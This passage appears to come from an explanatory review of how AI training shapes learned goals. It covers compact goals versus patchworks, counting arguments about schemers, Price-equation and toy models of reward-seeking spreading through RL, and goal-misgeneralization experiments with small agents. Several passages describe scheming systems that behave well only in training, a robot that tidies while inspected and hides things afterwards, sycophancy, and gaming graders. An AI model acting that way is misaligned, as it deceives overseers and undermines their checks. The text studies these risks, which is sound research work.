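Search adds almost nothing when there are two situations and doubles the total when there are 200. But the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which favours search. A rule like "cups go in the dishwasher" works in thousands of homes, and training has to produce it only once. The more situations overlap like this, the longer a patchwork can compete with search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say many of its assumptions are questionable.

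Their other argument is about description length. The route through a maze with 10,000 left-or-right junctions takes 10,000 bits to write down, and a program that solves any maze may well be shorter. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could then favour the general program even if training included only that one maze.

They also list obstacles to learning search. Developers usually use far more computation to train a system than to run it, which favours tuned heuristics, and so does any penalty on running time. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance. But search is easier for a network that can store intermediate results. Models that write out their working can do this, so running time is probably less of an obstacle for them than for most networks of 2019.

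Even a system that searches may not pursue one coherent goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it will, but add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having such a goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that drafts many operation plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They expect that a system given more drafts would find plans that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than creative ways of avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's administrator. They think more sophisticated searches would have the same weakness, but the example doesn't establish that.

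A compact goal may also be the wrong one. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to either. Hubinger and colleagues expect that several proxies will usually be simpler than the intended objective, because there are so many possible proxies.

Proxies can also reduce the work a system has to do. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out why stubbing a toe was bad for its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much quicker. But the human proxies that Hubinger and colleagues mention include food, community and mating, so this part of their case supports a patchwork of aims, even in a system that searches.

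### The case for a patchwork

Pope and Alex Turner start from how reward changes a learner. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley AI research centre CHAI, Turner and Pope hold that human values consist of many influences formed this way, each active in particular contexts. They call these influences shards.

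A similar argument applies to AI systems. Reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, even if the system doesn't represent the reward or aim at it. Those computations differ between situations, so training should leave a system with many drives, each triggered by situations like those that formed it.

The premise about reward is sound for standard methods, which adjust a network according to what it did and can't reinforce a strategy it has never tried. But the resulting drives need not be narrow. Children also meet verbs one at a time, yet they learn to add *-ed* to verbs they have never heard. Reward strengthens a computation in every situation where it helps, so one that helps in a thousand situations is strengthened more often than one that helps in a single situation. Whether local rewards produce narrow drives therefore depends on how much the situations have in common and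 on the network's inductive bias.

The drives may not stay equal. Someone who cares about their health may take a route that avoids the sweet shop. The desire for sweets is then triggered less often, gets less reinforcement and may fade. If drives that plan ahead can weaken the others in this way, a system that starts as a patchwork could end up with nearly a single goal. Shard theory allows for this, which makes it more plausible but harder to refute. Its early versions also gave no procedure for finding a shard in a network.

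### Is the patchwork really longer?

If training favours short descriptions, a model seems less likely to learn hundreds of separate drives than a search with one objective. In an online exchange, a defender of context-dependent goals replied that objectives can be compressed in the same way as plans. Search saves space because the system stores a way to produce plans instead of the plans themselves. The system could also store a way to produce objectives suited to the current situation.

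Suppose a robot works in 1,000 kinds of room, one for each combination of ten types of owner, ten uses and ten layouts. A separate 20-bit aim for each kind of room takes 20,000 bits. If owner, use and layout each contribute their own part of the aim, the robot needs only 30 parts of 20 bits, or 600 bits, plus the bits needed to combine them. A single 50-bit aim would be shorter still, but it could replace the others only if it earned the same reward as they do in all 1,000 kinds of room.

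The other side thought this was a dispute about words, because someone who tries to win at both chess and football has one goal, "winning", which takes a different form in each game. The defender disagreed, arguing that something that generates goals is not itself a goal, just as a language model is not a collection of sentences.

The difference does matter in an unfamiliar game. In losing chess, players win by getting rid of all their pieces. A player whose goal is winning will learn this and start giving pieces away. A player who derives aims from similar past games may keep protecting the queen, even after learning the rules. Simplicity therefore counts against an unorganized list of drives, but it doesn't rule out aims that vary with context and follow past training.

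### Can a patchwork turn into a principle?

A system that starts with a patchwork might simplify it later. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent could come to see its old values as instances of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Its clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare. An AI system that valued curiosity, access to tools and resources might end up valuing power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might end up trying to do what people would want under ideal conditions.

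Ngo expects a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. People rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food, and he thinks AI systems may systematize less than people do. Values can also get narrower. A system that values resources may end up valuing only money if it trains for long enough in an environment where money is the only resource.

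Commenters asked why an agent would give up values it already has. If it cares about three things for their own sake, finding a principle that covers all three doesn't give it a reason to care about the principle instead. It could use the principle as a shortcut and check now and then that this still serves the original three. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict. For example, people may say it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person and wrong to push someone in front of it, yet also say that killing with a lever is no different from killing by hand. He expects a capable mind to notice such problems and try to fix them.

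But an agent can fix a conflict without a general principle. One commenter suggested adding a special case, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", and compared this to chess experts, whose rules become finer and fuller of exceptions as they improve. Another asked why the agent wouldn't just follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people often do. Special cases make the patchwork longer, however. A few exceptions take little memory to store, as with irregular verbs, but thousands take a lot, so whether the goal ends up compact may depend on how many conflicts arise.

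Another objection was that no special process is needed to explain why people adopt broad aims. People find it easier to reason about countries than about millions of individuals, so they use broad aims as shortcuts and eventually forget that they were shortcuts. If that is the whole explanation, an agent with a reliable memory would keep its original values. Ngo agrees that this is part of what happens in people, but thinks the need for clear answers matters more. He also accepts that his proposal is speculative.

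Systematization can resemble overregularization, in which a child who used to say "went" applies the general rule and says "goed". Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian and starts to lie whenever it is useful. Children recover because they keep hearing other people say "went", but an agent that systematizes its values after training may get no such correction. Ngo suggests that unfamiliar situations might trigger systematization, in which case tests before release could miss it.

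### Counting possible goals

Some arguments about learned goals are based on how many possible goals would fit the training. A *schemer* is a system that behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue some other aim later. One such argument is that almost any long-term aim could motivate a schemer, while a system that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific aim. Most possible systems that earn high reward would therefore be schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

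Belrose and Pope take this argument from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith and reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A network that has learned the sums of 992 of these pairs could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 and still have a perfect training record. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 pairs would fail on new pairs, but networks trained to add do generalize.

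This is true even though networks can represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every candidate is equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show the difficulty. If we draw a random chord across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, to count goals, we could count descriptions, programs or settings of a network's weights, and each could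 give a different answer.

In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others defended a more careful version. If we count programs instead of functions, simple functions have an advantage because more programs compute them. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long and the general solution needs only 8. The other 12 bits can be anything, so 4,096 programs compute it. If each memorizing solution needs 18 bits, only four programs compute each one. The general solution is then more likely than all the memorizing solutions together, unless at least 1,024 of them fit the data.

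This count answers the comparison with addition, because it can predict that networks generalize. But it can't be used to predict which goal a network will learn, since nobody knows how much of the space of weights each goal takes up. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of an algorithm's code, but training may favour something else.

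One commenter on the 2026 post argued that goals friendly to humans would be rare almost however one counts possible goals. The post's author replied that most of the possible DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker the further it is from how developers train systems. That seems about right, because even if a count shows that a good outcome needs an explanation, training may provide one.

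Belrose and Pope also object that the counting argument assumes a system stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, so that the same machinery could pursue any goal. They argue that this would be inefficient, because the system would have to maintain knowledge and skills for goals it doesn't have. They expect systems to learn heuristics triggered by particular contexts, which people may or may not choose to summarize as a goal. Belrose has since said that they didn't mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

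The point about resources is convincing for a system with one job, but a general assistant gets a new task with every request, so its training does reward machinery that can pursue many aims. The user may supply the aim each time, so this machinery isn't evidence that the assistant also has a fixed aim of its own.

### What each shape predicts

The table sets out what we would expect from each shape, judging by these arguments and by the evidence on verbs and small networks.

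| Test | Compact goal | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour far from training | Keeps steering towards the same thing for as long as the system's skills hold up | Good where a case resembles training; elsewhere inaction or a misplaced habit |
| Changing irrelevant context | Little effect | Can change behaviour, because context determines which drive is active |
| Agreement across seeds | Runs agree, or split into a few groups with different goals | Runs agree on common cases and differ one by one on rare ones |
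| A few corrective examples | Change behaviour everywhere, or become stored exceptions | Change behaviour only in similar cases |
| Ablation | Removing one part disrupts the aim in every context and leaves skills intact | Removing one part disrupts some contexts only |

No single row is decisive. A robot with one correct aim will look like a patchwork if it can't recognize half the objects in a new building. A reward-seeking robot may behave differently when it sees a camera, because the camera is highly relevant to reward even though it has nothing to do with tidying. That change in behaviour wouldn't show that the robot has a patchwork.

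Evidence from corrections is also ambiguous. Suppose a robot has been hiding documents under the sofa, and ten corrective examples teach it to put them on the desk. If it stops hiding shoes and toys as well, it probably had one aim, which has now changed. If only its treatment of documents changes, it may have had a local rule for paper, or it may have kept its general aim and learned an exception for documents. Engineers could then test it with objects unlike any in training. A robot with the old aim should hide those too, while a robot with local rules should have no consistent response.

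### Which shape is safer?

Neither a compact goal nor a patchwork is inherently safer. Suppose three household robots with perfect training records start work in a care home, where they must deal with 1,000 objects on the floor. The first has the right goal, to put everything back where it belongs. The second has a proxy goal, to leave nothing visible on the floor. The third follows local rules. All three have the physical skills they need. The figures in this example are invented.

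In the training homes, the nearest hiding place, such as a cupboard, was always the right place for an object. In the care home, it is the right place for only 700 objects. The local rules correctly handle 800 ordinary objects and 60 of the 200 unfamiliar ones. Of the other 140 unfamiliar objects, 100 trigger no rule and 40 trigger the wrong one, so medical charts end up in the bin as waste paper.

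| Robot | Right place | Left on the floor | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aim | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy aim | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Local rules | 860 | 100 | 40 |

A robot with the right aim handles every new object well, and one with the proxy aim misbehaves just as reliably. The robot with local rules does less harm than the one with the proxy, but its mistakes are scattered, and fixing one may not fix the others. An inspector who checks 50 objects at random will almost certainly catch the proxy, but has about a one-in-eight chance of missing all 40 objects that the local rules misplace. If only five of those mistakes are dangerous, the inspector will miss all five more than three-quarters of the time.

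The proxy is easy to detect only because this robot behaves the same way when someone is checking. If it aimed to satisfy the inspector, it could put every object in the right place during the inspection and hide things afterwards. Such a compact goal could be harder to detect than any of the mistakes the local rules make.

### Where the comparison with verbs is weak

Applying the evidence from studies of inflection to goals is an inference, because those studies are not about goals. The inference is weaker in some respects than in others.

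Speakers agree on the past tense of most English verbs, so researchers can usually say whether a learner has applied the rule or stored an exception. An agent often faces situations where nobody has settled the right action, and it also becomes unclear what counts as an exception. If a robot leaves a half-finished jigsaw on the floor, that is an exception to "clear the floor", but it follows directly from "put every object where it belongs" if the jigsaw belongs on the floor until someone finishes it. Whether the robot has a rule with exceptions or just a rule can therefore depend on how we describe its aim.

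We also have to infer a goal from behaviour, which depends on beliefs and skills too. A robot that throws away a passport application may be following a rule to throw away paper, or it may have the right aim and mistake the form for junk mail. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values pressing the button will act the same as one that values the light. To tell them apart, someone has to disconnect the lamp or look inside the agent.

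Finally, an agent's actions affect what it encounters next. A child who says "goed" will still hear "went" the next day, but a robot that pushes a shoe under the sofa no longer sees the shoe, so it may never find out that the owner was looking for it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors and, once it gets the chance, scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. Testing this robot on one dusty floor at a time would not reveal the problem. So researchers who adapt the made-up-word test for agents need to run each test long enough for the agent to change its surroundings.

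## Mathematical models of which strategies training spreads

Reinforcement learning scores a system's attempts at a task and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Over many rounds, some habits become common and others nearly disappear, as traits do in a breeding population. In 2026, several research groups described this process with equations from population genetics. The equations help us work out when a general strategy should spread faster than a collection of local ones, but we can't use them to determine whether a finished system has a compact goal.

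AI systems can follow narrow or broad strategies. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, uses "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation inside an AI system that influences what it does. A narrow pattern might be "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera image, grab it". A broad one might be a habit of working out what the grader wants before starting any task.

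### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that it also describes a step of training. Give every output a score *s* for some trait, such as 1 if the output reasons about the grader and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies each output's probability by some weight *ω*, which is above 1 for outputs that become more likely. The average score *T* then changes by

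$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The first term, called selection, is the covariance between weight and trait. It is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. The second term, called transmission, covers any change in a given output's score.

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs include reasoning about the grader, and 90% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the rest. Overall, 66% succeed. If training reweights outputs by success, outputs with this reasoning get an average weight of 0.90/0.66, or 1.36, and the others get 0.60/0.66, or 0.91. The share with this reasoning rises from 20% to 27.3%. This increase of 7.3 percentage points equals the covariance between an output's weight and whether it includes such reasoning.

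Training in this example rewards only success, but reasoning about the grader also spreads because it happens to accompany success. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations.

Transmission is zero for any trait we can read off the text, such as whether it reasons about the grader, because the trait of a given text doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters when researchers measure a trait from a model's internal activity. For example, if the update changed how the model represents graders, so that a detector missed a tenth of the outputs that reason about the grader, the measured share would be 24.5% even though the true share had risen to 27.3%.

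### A test with misleading hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, here the tendency to go along with a suggested answer even when it is wrong. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Except in a control version of the training, each prompt also included an answer suggested by another person. This hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. They ran each version with three random seeds. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed with the hint.

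When hints were right 50% of the time, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three did. In the other versions, hints had almost no effect at the end of training. This makes sense because there were four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

The 50% result is the most interesting because some runs settled on a much worse strategy than they could have learned. Copying a hint that is right half the time earns the reward only half the time, while the model trained without hints learned to get 99% of the questions right. Copying probably earned more reward than calculating while the model was still bad at arithmetic, and once nearly every answer copied the hint, training had few other answers to select from.

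The researchers used the Price equation to calculate the change in sycophancy, and their result differed from the measured change by less than 1.6 percentage points, averaged over seeds. This match is less impressive than it sounds because the equation holds exactly for any reweighting. They also took the weights from the model after each update, so they were explaining a change that had already happened. Their calculation could still have been wrong because they estimated the terms from a limited sample of outputs. They describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

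### From accounting to forecasting

A forecast needs an assumption about how the weights will depend on reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, makes one for a common method called GRPO. In this method the model writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's "advantage" measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *π* of answers and has a mean advantage *Ā*, the report assumes that each batch raises the behaviour's log-weight, which sets how likely it is, by

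$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A},$$

where *κη* is a single constant for the whole training recipe.

Under this formula, a common, slightly useful behaviour can gain more per batch than a rare, very useful one. A behaviour that appears in 50% of answers with a mean advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05 units per batch, while one that appears in 1% of answers with a mean advantage of 1 gains 0.01. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer". It may also partly explain what happened with the hints.

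The developers fitted the constant to one run and used it to predict how much reward different parts of the training would gain. Prevalence before reinforcement learning, combined with advantage, gave better predictions than prevalence alone. Their equations imply that reward rises only while answers to the same prompt differ in reward, and levels off near the share of problems the model could already solve at least once in several tries. On this account, training mostly spreads strategies the model already has.

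That makes it less suited to strategies that take shape during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. Next it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each stage the agent lost less reward, and its estimated complexity rose. Someone forecasting from the agent's first habits would have needed some way to anticipate the last one.

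### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, is about when we should expect training to produce a model that habitually thinks about reward and acts on those thoughts. A model can instead learn which actions earn reward without ever thinking about reward. At the extreme, it could memorize a lookup table of good actions.

The essay divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on local skill. Both kinds succeed more often with practice, and both can eventually reach the same maximum success rate. The *skill gap* is how much more often attempts that reason about reward succeed than those that rely on local skill. *Learnability* is how fast a kind of attempt improves when the model uses it.

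The next table illustrates the two with invented numbers and the simple reweighting from before. Attempts that reason about reward succeed 90% of the time in every round. The others start at 60% and improve by a fixed amount each round until they also reach 90%.

| Improvement of local skill per round | Final share, starting from 20% | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
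| 5 points | 49% | 3.7% |
| 10 points | 35% | 2.1% |
| 15 points | 31% | 1.8% |

Reward-seeking spreads only while it has an advantage over local skill. Once local skill catches up, the mixture of the two stops changing. Reward-seeking's final share stays small if local skill improves quickly or reward-seeking starts out rare. In the essay's version, the less common kind of attempt also gets less practice, which handicaps it further. Reward-seeking can still win without an initial skill gap if it improves fast enough to pull ahead.

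*Transfer* is how much practice in one environment helps in another, where an environment is a type of task with its own grader. Suppose there are *N* equally similar environments and that practice in each one counts as a fraction *c* of practice in any other. If transfers simply add up, as the essay assumes, learning in each environment speeds up by a factor of

$$1 + (N-1)\,c.$$

Suppose a general strategy has a *c* of 0.1 and a local skill has a *c* of 0.01. The first two columns of speeds below assume that each environment gets the same amount of training, regardless of how many environments there are. The last two assume that a fixed total amount of training is divided among the environments.

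| Environments | General, same training each | Local, same training each | General, fixed total | Local, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 11 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 101 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

With one environment, the general strategy and the local skill are learned equally fast. With 1,001, the general strategy is learned about nine times as fast. This advantage can't exceed a factor of ten, because the general strategy's transfer is ten times the local skill's, so adding environments eventually makes little difference.

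Reward-seeking involves a habit of thinking about reward and a skill at doing it well, and both can transfer between environments. According to *Physics of RL*, if the skill transfers very well, adding environments always favours reward-seeking. If the skill transfers about as well as the habit, more environments help only when reward-seeking already has a positive skill gap or is very easy to learn. In the cases the essay works out, more environments can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and each tenfold drop in that probability requires multiplying the number of environments by about the same factor.

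The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another, where transfer between them depends on how similar they are. Reward-seeking again becomes more common as environments are added, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

### Where the toy model is unrealistic

*Physics of RL* lists several of its own assumptions as unrealistic:

- getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't make reward-seeking attempts any better, or the reverse
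- transfers from different environments add up in a straight line
- every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between
- reward-seeking is a single quantity

The first assumption may make the essay underestimate reward-seeking. A model that thinks about the grader still has to write the code or solve the equation, so it could use whatever local skill it has. The essay also assumes that training takes place in all environments at once, though it reports that a sequence of increasingly hard environments seems to give similar results.

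One commenter wanted the toy model to include the resources needed to develop each strategy. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skills, developing it may not be worthwhile. But if one general strategy replaces hundreds of separate skills, the resources saved could favour it even if it starts out very weak. Description length captures the same trade-off for verbs.

The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers well between tasks without being reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked presumably does too. More varied training should favour whichever strategy transfers and succeeds, and nothing in the equations is specific to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Not all tests on real models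 find that reward-seeking increases, either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for an increase in the open model Olmo 3 and found none.

### Variety when the amount of training is fixed

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a shared way to test arguments that people had mostly made in words, and says that the researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the toy model's argument that more varied training favours general strategies.

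Ordinary training runs are a poor test of this argument because developers who add environments often add training too, so we can't tell which change affected the model. The last two columns of the table above suggest why variety alone could have an effect. Dividing the training among 1,001 environments slows the general strategy to a tenth of its original speed, but it slows the local skill to about a hundredth. The general strategy wins because its competitors are trained so little. If training stops early, the model may not have learned much of either.

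Hubinger and colleagues' argument that variety favours search also relies on dividing a fixed amount of effort among many situations. They compared search with separately tuned responses, but the general strategy here can be anything that transfers, including a simple habit such as checking one's work.

### One generalist or many specialists

So far, the general strategy has been useful on average across environments. But environments sometimes make conflicting demands, and developers often alternate between kinds of training, such as imitating good answers and earning reward. A group of AI safety researchers proposed in 2026 that the result depends on whether a single solution can meet all the demands and on how easily the system can tell the environments apart.

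| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared solution | One generalist | One generalist |
| Conflicting demands | Specialists, with a router that picks one | Churn: each phase of training partly overwrites the last |

Suppose the household robot trains in homes where loose paper is worth keeping and in offices where it is waste. Homes and offices look different, so the robot could learn one habit for each and a way to choose between them. In a home office with a filing cabinet, it might choose the office habit and throw away a passport application. If the robot instead alternated between two identical flats whose owners wanted opposite things done with loose paper, it would have no basis for choosing and would keep relearning whichever habit the current owner rewarded.

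A specialist can make tests misleading. The robot might behave perfectly in every home where engineers inspect it and quite differently in a warehouse. The researchers don't consider a generalist clearly safer, because a strategy that helps in many environments could include acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

The ability to tell environments apart can also limit a bad habit to some of them. Puria (2026) notes in *Puria's Shortform* that models which seek high scores tend to follow automated graders to the letter, but do this less when a human is judging. If developers removed a model's knowledge of automated graders, it might stop associating the habit with them and start treating people the same way. Puria offers this as a possible scenario, not the most likely one.

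The proposal has no equations yet, and its categories overlap. One commenter objected that a router and its specialists, taken together, are also a strategy that works everywhere, and the researchers agreed that one structure can contain another. Whether demands conflict also depends on how we describe them. "Keep paper" and "throw paper away" conflict, but "do what this owner wants with paper" satisfies both, if the robot can find out what the owner wants.

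How often the training tasks change may also affect which strategy a network learns. In an experiment that built on the regression tasks described earlier, researchers changed the set of tasks while transformers were training. Some networks kept updating a memorized set of tasks, and others learned the general method. Networks were more likely to keep updating a memorized set when the tasks changed more slowly.

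### Are environments like verbs?

The number of environments resembles type frequency in word learning, and the number of attempts in each environment resembles token frequency. A strategy that applies to all tasks is more useful to a model trained on many kinds of task, much as a rule is more useful to a child who hears *-ed* on many different verbs. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer attempts for each one.

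The two effects have different causes, though. In Yang's account, a rule saves search time, and the share of exceptions it can have shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The toy model of reward-seeking has no such limit on exceptions. More environments help the general strategy as long as it has an advantage on average, even if it fails in many of them.

Environments are also harder to count than verbs. "Walk" and "jump" are clearly different, but a thousand coding tasks with the same kind of grader might count as one environment or a thousand, depending on how much of what a model learns on one task transfers to the others. Developers would have to measure this transfer before they could say how varied their training is.

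Variety doesn't always do more than repetition, as Friedman and colleagues found with their small language model. The regular past tense is correct for every verb that isn't an exception, but a strategy can earn reward in every training environment and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues' networks learned the word-order rule more consistently when their sentences were more varied but mostly uninterrupted. For goals, training in a thousand environments whose graders all overlook the same kind of cheating could likewise make cheating more general.

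## Experiments on goals in small trained agents

In a small game, experimenters know which goal they rewarded and can rearrange the game world to see what the agent follows. Most of these experiments use the design described earlier for language tasks, in which two solutions fit the training data and lead to different behavior only in the test.

### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

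An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes reach it by chance, so we need a baseline to judge the strength of the effect. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have done slightly better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava, even if it wasn't seeking the coin at all.

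When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and randomizing more levels made it more reliable still.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit what the agent did, so the researchers tested the agent on levels where it could walk through the end wall. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases, so the two parts had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

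"Go right" applies to any level, so the agent seems to have learned a compact rule for the wrong goal. But a collection of local reactions, such as jumping when an obstacle is close, could also carry it to the right. We can't tell from the behaviour alone which of these it learned.

In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half the keys. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible had always helped them earn reward.

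### Goals that are partly wrong

The learned goal can also lie somewhere between the intended one and a proxy. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields" worked about equally well.

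In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still took some apples, so its preference for shields was between the two extremes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. The agent received its past rewards as input, so a reward-seeking agent could have noticed the penalties and tried another order. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of skill that did less harm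 than competently following the wrong partner.

In a third game, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always helped. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. The agent's own progress, without any outside change, took it into a situation unlike its earlier training.

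### A maze solver drawn to two places

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to control a mouse searching mazes for cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these networks, for which the cheese had always been in the top-right five-by-five squares in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

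The researchers tried to predict the agent's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula based on three distances raised this to 82.4%. Even after they controlled for the length of the walk, the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

This fits a patchwork of heuristics, but it would also fit a single formula, possibly quite short, that weighs the pull of the cheese against the pull of the corner.

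Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, at a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity in those eleven with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

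These channels may only record where the cheese is. Editing them would then redirect the mouse without changing its goal, just as moving the cross on a treasure map would make the hunter dig elsewhere for the same treasure. Another experiment is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers measured how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the network ran. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese and mostly headed for the corner. It may have lost one drive and kept another, which the earlier table of predictions counts as evidence for a patchwork, or it may just have been unable to see the cheese, since the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding it.

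### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It seemed to have learned the goal's colour and not its shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a more specific explanation. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. A green line looks the same in the green grid as the yellow line did, but has no brightness of its own in the red grid.

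The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. An agent's apparent preference for shape or colour depended largely on which grid it had happened to use.

This was only part of the explanation. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green line and a red one explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. One agent preferred both lines to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a study with a few seeds would probably have missed it.

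### Scoring 276 choices

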